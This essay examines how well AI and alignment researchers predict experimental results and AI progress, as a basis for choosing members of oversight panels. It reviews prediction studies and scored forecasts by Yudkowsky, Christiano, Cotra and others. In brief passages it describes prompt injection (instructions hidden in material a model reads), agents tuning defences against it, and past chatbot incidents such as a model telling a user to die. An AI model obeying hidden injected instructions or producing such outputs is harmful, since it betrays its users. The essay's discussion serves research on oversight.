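The majority picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs, no better than a coin flip. If each researcher had been right 60% of the time and had made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right on about 68% of pairs, and a score this low would have been very unlikely. So most of these researchers probably had little ability to pick the winner, unless they shared many of the same misconceptions. There is some evidence that they did, since Wen and colleagues found that people often fell for mathematically complex ideas that did not work.

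The 60% doesn't show that a few people could predict the results, because Wen and colleagues chose the best person on each topic using the same answers they then counted. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number here, the best of the five would get about 69% right. The researchers' best scores were therefore no higher than luck alone would produce.

Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the rate at which conference reviewers agree. But each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people flipping coins would agree with it 69% of the time, only slightly less often than the researchers did.

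None of this shows that researchers are all equally bad at predicting results. Nine questions are far too few to identify someone who is right 60% of the time, because on many sets of nine that person would do no better than someone guessing at random. The difference from chance would reach two standard errors after about 100 independent pairs, which would take roughly 15 hours at the same pace. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer but reasonable for someone who may soon help decide whether a powerful model is safe.

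The researchers also had to pick a winner every time and could not mark a pair as too close to call. Recognising such cases may matter a great deal. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in the natural sciences, domain experts were right only about 20% of the time overall, but they were right on 80% of the questions they had rated most predictable and 5% of those they had rated least predictable. A selector should therefore ask for probabilities, because two candidates who pick the same number of winners may differ greatly in how well they know which of their picks to trust.

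### What later studies of AI models add

Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system got 77% of all 1,585 test pairs right, while ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did little better than chance. No one seems to have repeated their test with a new group of researchers, and later work has concentrated on the models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, describes similar training for much smaller models, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

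By October 2026, ordinary models could do much better than chance on a related task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by giving them a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asking for the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt for 82% of 269 ideas. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results, and it tended to underestimate large changes. The test may have been easier than choosing between two published methods, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and some of those may have been easy to spot. The study did not test any people on the task.

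The accuracy of one model, GPT-6 Astra, varied greatly by subject. Its predictions explained 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another. If people are equally uneven, a candidate who predicts one kind of experiment well may have no special ability to predict another, so selectors will need to test candidates on many kinds.

Bansal and colleagues also had two different models carry out the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result. This is some evidence that an idea's success doesn't depend mostly on who carries it out, and so that these questions have answers. But many ideas changed the score so little that even the direction of the change could have depended on how the data happened to be divided. A test should leave out questions about those ideas or count them as ties.

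### How ratings changed after people carried out the ideas

Reviewers often have to rate a research idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such ratings still held after the ideas were carried out. They used 43 ideas that expert reviewers had already rated, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited 43 other researchers to carry out the ideas and randomly assigned each one an idea from a topic that person had chosen. These researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method.

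Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing which ideas had come from AI. The table gives the average ratings out of 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

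Reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas to the human ones before anyone carried them out. Afterwards, ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more on every measure and ended up slightly lower than those of the human ideas. That final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

Ratings of an idea before and after the experiments were weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. These correlations are uncertain, because with 43 ideas a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, and averages of a few reviewers' opinions are noisy. The later ratings are also opinions, although the reviewers could see the experimental results and code.

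The reviewers as a group overrated the AI's ideas, so scoring candidates by their agreement with other reviewers would have favored those who made this mistake. This is a risk when choosing a panel to evaluate AI-generated research.

Si and colleagues did not look for reviewers who had avoided the mistake, and different reviewers rated the ideas before and after the projects were carried out. Their design could be used to find such reviewers if every candidate predicted how all 43 projects would turn out. The same 4,400 hours of work would then produce 43 scored predictions for each candidate.

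### Comparing AI agents' methods with researchers' ideas

Alignment researchers took part in a comparison that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, wrote and ran training programs, and used the benchmark scores to keep improving their methods.

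The study collected 30 human ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They chose the problem they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method through an online form. They could use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. The team then carried out each accepted idea three times and scored it on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods.

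The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems people had chosen. On three of them, no human idea both improved the benchmark scores and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. But the conditions were uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each problem had about four human ideas on average. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it also benefited more from luck.

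The study's description of how the team handled the human ideas includes no ranking or forecast. A second expert checked each idea for soundness, clarity and compliance with the rules, then approved it, asked for corrections or rejected it. The team tested only the accepted ideas, so the results can't show whether the rejections were right. The comparison therefore tests who produces better methods without testing who can recognise them. The team missed an opportunity here, because each of the 28 researchers could have predicted the scores of the other people's ideas in an afternoon. Two members of the team had also worked on Wen and colleagues' study of that skill.

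The experiments also suggest better questions for candidates than which idea will score highest, such as whether a method will carry over to other benchmarks. In one run, the agents tried to improve a model's resistance to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the material a model is reading. They could see their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a second, similar benchmark and lowered the score on a third. Chen and colleagues say that how well a method carries over depends on which benchmark the agents optimise, and that this is hard to foresee. A candidate who could foresee it would be useful on a panel, because reviewing an honesty test requires the same kind of judgment.

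Jaffe and Sherburn gave people a fairer chance to compete. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight machine learning problems, and let them design experiments one after another while the same AI agent wrote all the code. The best model was still more than twice as efficient as the best human attempt (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37 times), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. A selector could use this set-up to test candidates who are poor programmers, but each attempt can take 40 hours of computing time and up to five days. The human benchmark is also the best attempt on each problem, so it does not show how much the experts differed.

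### A standing record of predictions

Researchers could collect the missing evidence by routinely recording predictions. Before running an experiment, a laboratory would write a question with an exact threshold and a date, such as whether a training method will reduce false answers on a new honesty test by at least half before 1 March. Each candidate would privately give a probability and a sentence or two of explanation. Someone who had not seen the forecasts would decide the answer, which would avoid the main problem with Casper's scoring.

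The laboratory would also have to record failed and unpublished experiments. Otherwise candidates could do well just by predicting that new methods work, since papers mostly report successes. People running an experiment should not earn a score for predicting it, because they know more than the others and can influence the result.

The panel would need a baseline for the candidates' scores. Comparing them with the score of a simple rule, such as always forecasting the past success rate of similar experiments, would show whether the questions take any skill. Comparing them with a good AI model's score would show whether a candidate adds anything to what the panel could get from software.

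AI agents make such questions much easier to produce. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, each of which took about half an hour to train. They described every method before training it, and the system froze the descriptions so that nobody could rewrite them after seeing the result. If candidates had read a sample of those descriptions and predicted the scores, each could have had a hundred predictions checked within days. Those would be worth far fewer than a hundred independent predictions, though, since the agents often converged on variations of one method.

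A selector who needs scores sooner could ask candidates to predict the results of experiments that are finished but unpublished. The survey about emergent misalignment worked this way, with the true result listed among invented ones. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A larger survey using several laboratories' unpublished results could score every candidate on the same day. The main risk is leaks, because researchers at the company that ran an experiment may have already heard the result.

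### Experiments chosen by rivals

Most experiments reveal little about which of two good researchers has better judgment, because both expect roughly the same result. One proposal is for two experts with opposing views to choose an experiment together, looking for one where their predictions differ. The experts might be Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, and Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of such dangers. People from both camps would run the experiment. The two experts would bet publicly on the outcome and agree in advance that the loser will concede.

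Such an agreement is proposed because, without one, people on both sides can say that a new result about AI supports what they thought all along. Tetlock found a similar tendency in experts, who often remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they really had.

Choosing experiments this way can save a lot of time. Suppose researchers A and B start out equally credible, and A's probabilities are correct.

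| | Ordinary experiment | Experiment chosen for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability of "yes" | 60% | 80% |
| B's probability of "yes" | 55% | 30% |
| Evidence for A if the answer is yes | 1.09 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Evidence for B if the answer is no | 1.13 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Typical number of experiments before the odds favour A by 20 to 1 | About 590 | About 6 |

A selector with many candidates could get much the same benefit by collecting quick forecasts on a long list of planned experiments, then asking laboratories to run the ones on which the forecasts differ most. Candidates would have to finalise their forecasts before seeing each other's, or they might exaggerate to get their favourite experiment chosen.

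Predicting an experiment's result better than a rival doesn't show that someone is a good judge, since the rival may be worse than a simple rule. The result may also depend on details that neither person thought important, which would give the loser a reasonable excuse. Agreeing on the design beforehand makes such excuses less convincing but can't rule them all out.

A harder problem is that the rivals may not find an experiment on which their predictions differ. One researcher may think that good behaviour in today's models is strong evidence about far more capable ones, while another thinks it is almost worthless as evidence. Both may still expect the same behaviour from every model that anyone can test this year. Discovering this would show the selector that they disagree about what today's models imply about later ones, but they would score equally on this year's experiments.

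## What do the public forecasts of alignment researchers show?

Alignment researchers have made public claims about the future of AI for more than twenty years, and events have now settled some of them. But only a few include a date and a probability. Most were made in essays and debates, and readers disagree about what the researcher predicted.

### Garfinkel's case against special deference to Yudkowsky

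People have argued more about Eliezer Yudkowsky's record than about any other alignment researcher's. He did as much as anyone to develop the case that misaligned AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he was saying publicly that it almost certainly would. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) gave six examples in arguing that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

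| What Yudkowsky claimed or did | When | Garfinkel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result | 1999 | Fairly clearly wrong |
| Expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Fairly clearly wrong |
| Expected a small team with little computing power to produce a sudden, world-changing leap in AI | 2008 | Unresolved, but far too confident |
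| Treated early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | Early 2010s | Disputable: the arguments had large gaps |
| Relied on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to infer how advanced AI will behave | Mid-2010s | Disputable: later critics found little force in them |
| Did not publicly take this mixed record into account | Up to 2022 | A reason to trust his current judgments less |

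The 2008 claim comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined programmers with a few deep insights writing, in their basement, an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. His reasons included that a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and that a small improvement in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. Garfinkel finds Yudkowsky's reasons too weak for such an extreme prediction and thinks the next decade fit Hanson's view better, although Hanson also praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

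Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something in the post. He included the nanotechnology forecast despite its age because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's current one. Both times, Yudkowsky was much more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

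### Disowned views, selected cases and vague claims

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was about 20 when he made the two clearest mistakes, and that he has disowned them. He tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He has also written that in 1999 he had not yet read the research on cognitive biases, and that almost nobody around him put probabilities on forecasts. This is a good reason not to assume he still reasons the same way. But a selector who disregards the two mistakes entirely also loses the only resolved forecasts on Garfinkel's list, and so has less evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment without any added evidence that it is good.

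Another objection is that a critic could write a similar list about any prominent figure. Suppose two researchers each made 40 bold forecasts, and one got 6 wrong while the other got 12 wrong. A critic could list six embarrassing failures for either researcher, and the lists would look equally bad. Only a count across all 40 of each researcher's forecasts would show that one was wrong twice as often. Garfinkel later explained that he had picked the examples that came to mind, and had dropped a stronger claim because he couldn't show that the examples were representative. He also conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about deference, and said he might remove the example about coherence arguments. He still thinks the record shows a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

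The researcher Richard Ngo added that people who never make big claims have no failures to list. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious people also tend to shift their stated views towards everyone else's, which makes them look well calibrated even if they contribute nothing. This objection seems right about essays, but it is weaker when a selector gives every candidate the same questions, because then nobody can protect their record by keeping quiet.

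Vagueness is the hardest problem to fix after a forecast has been made. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute predicted that its AI would arrive "sometime between 2005 and 2020" and called this only a guess. If he was 70% sure of that range, his Brier score is 0.49, and one such miss means little. If he was 90% sure, the score is 0.81 and the mistake is more serious. He gave no probability, so readers choose one according to how charitable they are. They disagree in the same way about his 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky says he came off better, Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side has held up better on the central question, and one of Garfinkel's critics would rate Hanson much lower than Garfinkel does.

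Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would correct for this instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and Ngo puts them at 10%. Ngo's suggestion is to halve Yudkowsky's figure and give it 30% of the weight, with the rest on his own:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The result is about twice Ngo's own estimate, and he thinks a factor of two rarely changes which research deserves funding. He sees learning which ideas to take seriously as the main reason to defer to someone like Yudkowsky. Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

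An oversight panel needs both abilities. It would benefit from someone who raises objections that nobody else has thought of, but it also has to estimate how likely an AI agent is to be scheming, and an error of a factor of two matters there. Ngo's method would work for those estimates too if the selector knew how much to correct each person's figures. Halving them was only an illustration, and nobody could estimate the right correction from two old forecasts that didn't state probabilities.

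### What has happened to the claims that were open in 2022

The 2008 prediction had three parts: a small team, little computing power and a sudden leap. Events have gone against the first two, since no group with a small computer is ahead of everyone else. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimate that the leading American AI companies are within two months of one another, and find that computing power has mostly grown as fast as they had predicted.

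The sudden leap could still happen. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026) that nothing so far had ruled out an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, before the end of the year. People would also find it hard to agree on whether a leap was sudden enough to count. One of Yudkowsky's defenders says the basic argument for AI risk holds whether the leap takes a week or ten years, although Yudkowsky probably expected closer to a week. Most plausible futures would fit the wider range.

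Events have not settled the other two disputed examples. Yudkowsky's estimate of around 50% in the early 2010s could have been reasonable even if misaligned AI never causes a catastrophe, and if it does cause one, his arguments at the time could still have had gaps. The dispute about coherence arguments is conceptual, and Garfinkel changed his mind about that example because commenters showed him a more favourable interpretation of Yudkowsky's argument.

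### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have one disagreement that anyone can score, about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In November 2021, Christiano put the probability at 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky, who had done less research, put it at at least 16%. Christiano (2022) restated the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and then settled on treating Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

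In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's description of the conditions: two 4.5-hour exam sessions, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved "yes", with Christiano's agreement.

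The likelihood ratio shows how much this should change anyone's trust in the two men. It is the probability Yudkowsky gave to what happened, divided by the probability Christiano gave to it:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of their trust and Christiano one-third. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, and his share would have risen only to 52%. That shift would have been smaller because both men thought gold was unlikely.

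Christiano worked out the same weights in advance, but a commenter objected that doubling anyone's weight over this was far too much and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. The forecasts compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, on a subject in which he had never worked. A selector wants to know whose general understanding of AI is better, and the person with the better understanding won't always give the better number. Suppose that person does so 60% of the time on questions like this one. The ratio is then

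(0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.08) / (0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.08) = 0.128 / 0.112 = 1.14

and trust in Yudkowsky should rise from 50% to just 53%.

Even if Yudkowsky's 16% were exactly right every time and the forecasts reflected only good judgment, it would typically take about 87 independent questions like this one for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in his favour over Christiano. Both did worse than someone who always said 50%, who would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Yudkowsky scored 0.71 and Christiano 0.85. Domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave low probabilities, averaging 8.6% on much the same question. But one commenter on Christiano's post said 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. The result is therefore some evidence about how Yudkowsky compares with Christiano, but very little about how he compares with other candidates.

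Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. In 2025, every model failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Christiano had said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that problem, so nobody can calculate a ratio. Several AI systems got perfect scores in 2026, after the deadline.

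In his post, Christiano did something unusual by saying beforehand how the result would change his views. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", or very abrupt progress, from 30% to 50%. Readers can later check whether he changed his mind as much as he said he would. He and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could take a comparable risk, but they found no clear-cut disagreement that would resolve in time. They probably disagree most about questions that can't be scored yet.

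### The forecasts for 2025

A larger set of forecasts dates from late 2024, when AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results and counts 421 participants, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Not all of them were alignment researchers, but these views are common in the AI safety community.

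| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
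| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more and much too low on Cybench. It missed revenue by about half, partly because the starting figure in the survey was outdated. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in particular areas. OpenAI did so in all three areas that could be scored, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

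Participants could also give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it. This is good calibration for a group, but it is weak evidence about any one member, because a perfectly calibrated person who gave seven such ranges would still have a 15% chance of getting three or more wrong.

Several people who work on AI risk let the organisers publish their names, including Cotra, who came third. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 participants, slightly fewer than Epoch AI counts. The overall ranking is a little unfair to Kokotajlo because he answered before OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. He came eighth of the 138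 people who forecast before the announcement, and Vollmer came eighth of the 275 who forecast after it.

Finishing in the top tenth is some evidence of skill at this kind of forecasting. But only ten questions resolved, and several were closely related. Even on ten independent questions, the better of the two researchers in the earlier Brier score example would be ahead only 74% of the time. Cotra came third because most other people did worse. When she reviewed her own answers, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of about $17 billion (Cotra, 2026).

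The forecasting scores don't settle the larger disagreements within the field either. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse at forecasting the benchmarks than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think those scores mean less.

### When forecasters grade themselves

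In January 2026 Cotra published ten more predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In August she graded them early with the help of two AI models. Among the easier tasks, AI had already completed a difficult video game and solved the Olympiad's hardest problem, and had probably written a simple story game of the required length. Among the harder ones, she thought AI had beaten "in spirit" her prediction about producing publishable mathematics, although some people doubted that an AI could explain its work well enough to write the paper.

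Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities may still prove well calibrated, since they imply about four successes in the easier group and one in the harder group by December. Although she is an experienced forecaster and chose specific tasks, she had trouble deciding whether AI had completed several of them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of AI progress. They estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. That figure is an average across categories, which they prefer because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Their score for the length of coding tasks that AI can do is 104% or 66%, depending on whether they compare reality with their model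 or with their published graph, which contained an error. They disclose all of this, but a less scrupulous forecaster could report only the best figure.

An outsider's grading can avoid that temptation, but it doesn't make vague claims any clearer. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight major predictions from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. After two years, it rates three as on track and one, his expectation that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It gives no verdict on the other four, rating two as open and two as too early to grade.

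### What alignment researchers know about one another

Predictions about what other researchers believe can be scored immediately. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. Participants said how much they agreed with various statements, then how much they thought the alignment community agreed.

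Most of the researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected the community to see safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, and overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how highly it valued intelligence. But they were very accurate about which research directions their colleagues found promising. Their colleagues favored evaluations and interpretability most, then practical work such as preventing deception, then using AI to solve alignment, and then theoretical work.

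The survey measures how well researchers know the field's opinions. Someone could predict perfectly that colleagues favour interpretability with no idea whether it will work. Jobs, grants and papers make the popularity of a research direction easy to see, while colleagues' timelines may be harder to guess because the people with the most alarming views write about them most. Berg and colleagues also found that respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, so the most popular directions were only the best of a set that most respondents considered inadequate.

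The mistake about timelines is a reason for a selector to ask researchers for their own views rather than what they think the field believes. A newcomer who deferred to what seemed to be the consensus on timelines would probably have adopted a view that most of the field did not hold. Prelec's method, which picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, would favour "no" on whether such AI would arrive within five years, though nobody will be able to check that answer fully until 2029. The method would be almost no use on research directions, because people's predictions matched the actual opinions.

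### Forecasting AI and judging alignment methods

Nearly all the scored forecasts above are about what AI will be able to do, how much money it will make or how the public will react. None is a judgment about which alignment methods work. Researchers may have kept scored records of such judgments privately or published them where few people noticed. Casper's predictions about sparse autoencoders come closer, but they were about what one paper would contain.

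One prediction in *AI 2027* does concern how models behave. It was that by late 2025, AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. AI Futures Project names the "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample but is unsure how far it counts, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. Even if it were clear whether the prediction came true, that would not show which training method was responsible.

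Skill at forecasting capabilities may not carry over to judging alignment methods, and disagreements about those methods may be much larger than the one about the Olympiad. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, one commenter asked how likely a representative set of existing alignment papers was to help a newcomer become an effective alignment researcher. The commenter would have said more than 50%, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say less than 1%. If that guess is right, one clear success would count 50 to 1 against Yudkowsky, whereas the gold medal counted 2 to 1 in his favour. But the two would first have to agree on what makes an alignment researcher effective, which is much of what they disagree about.
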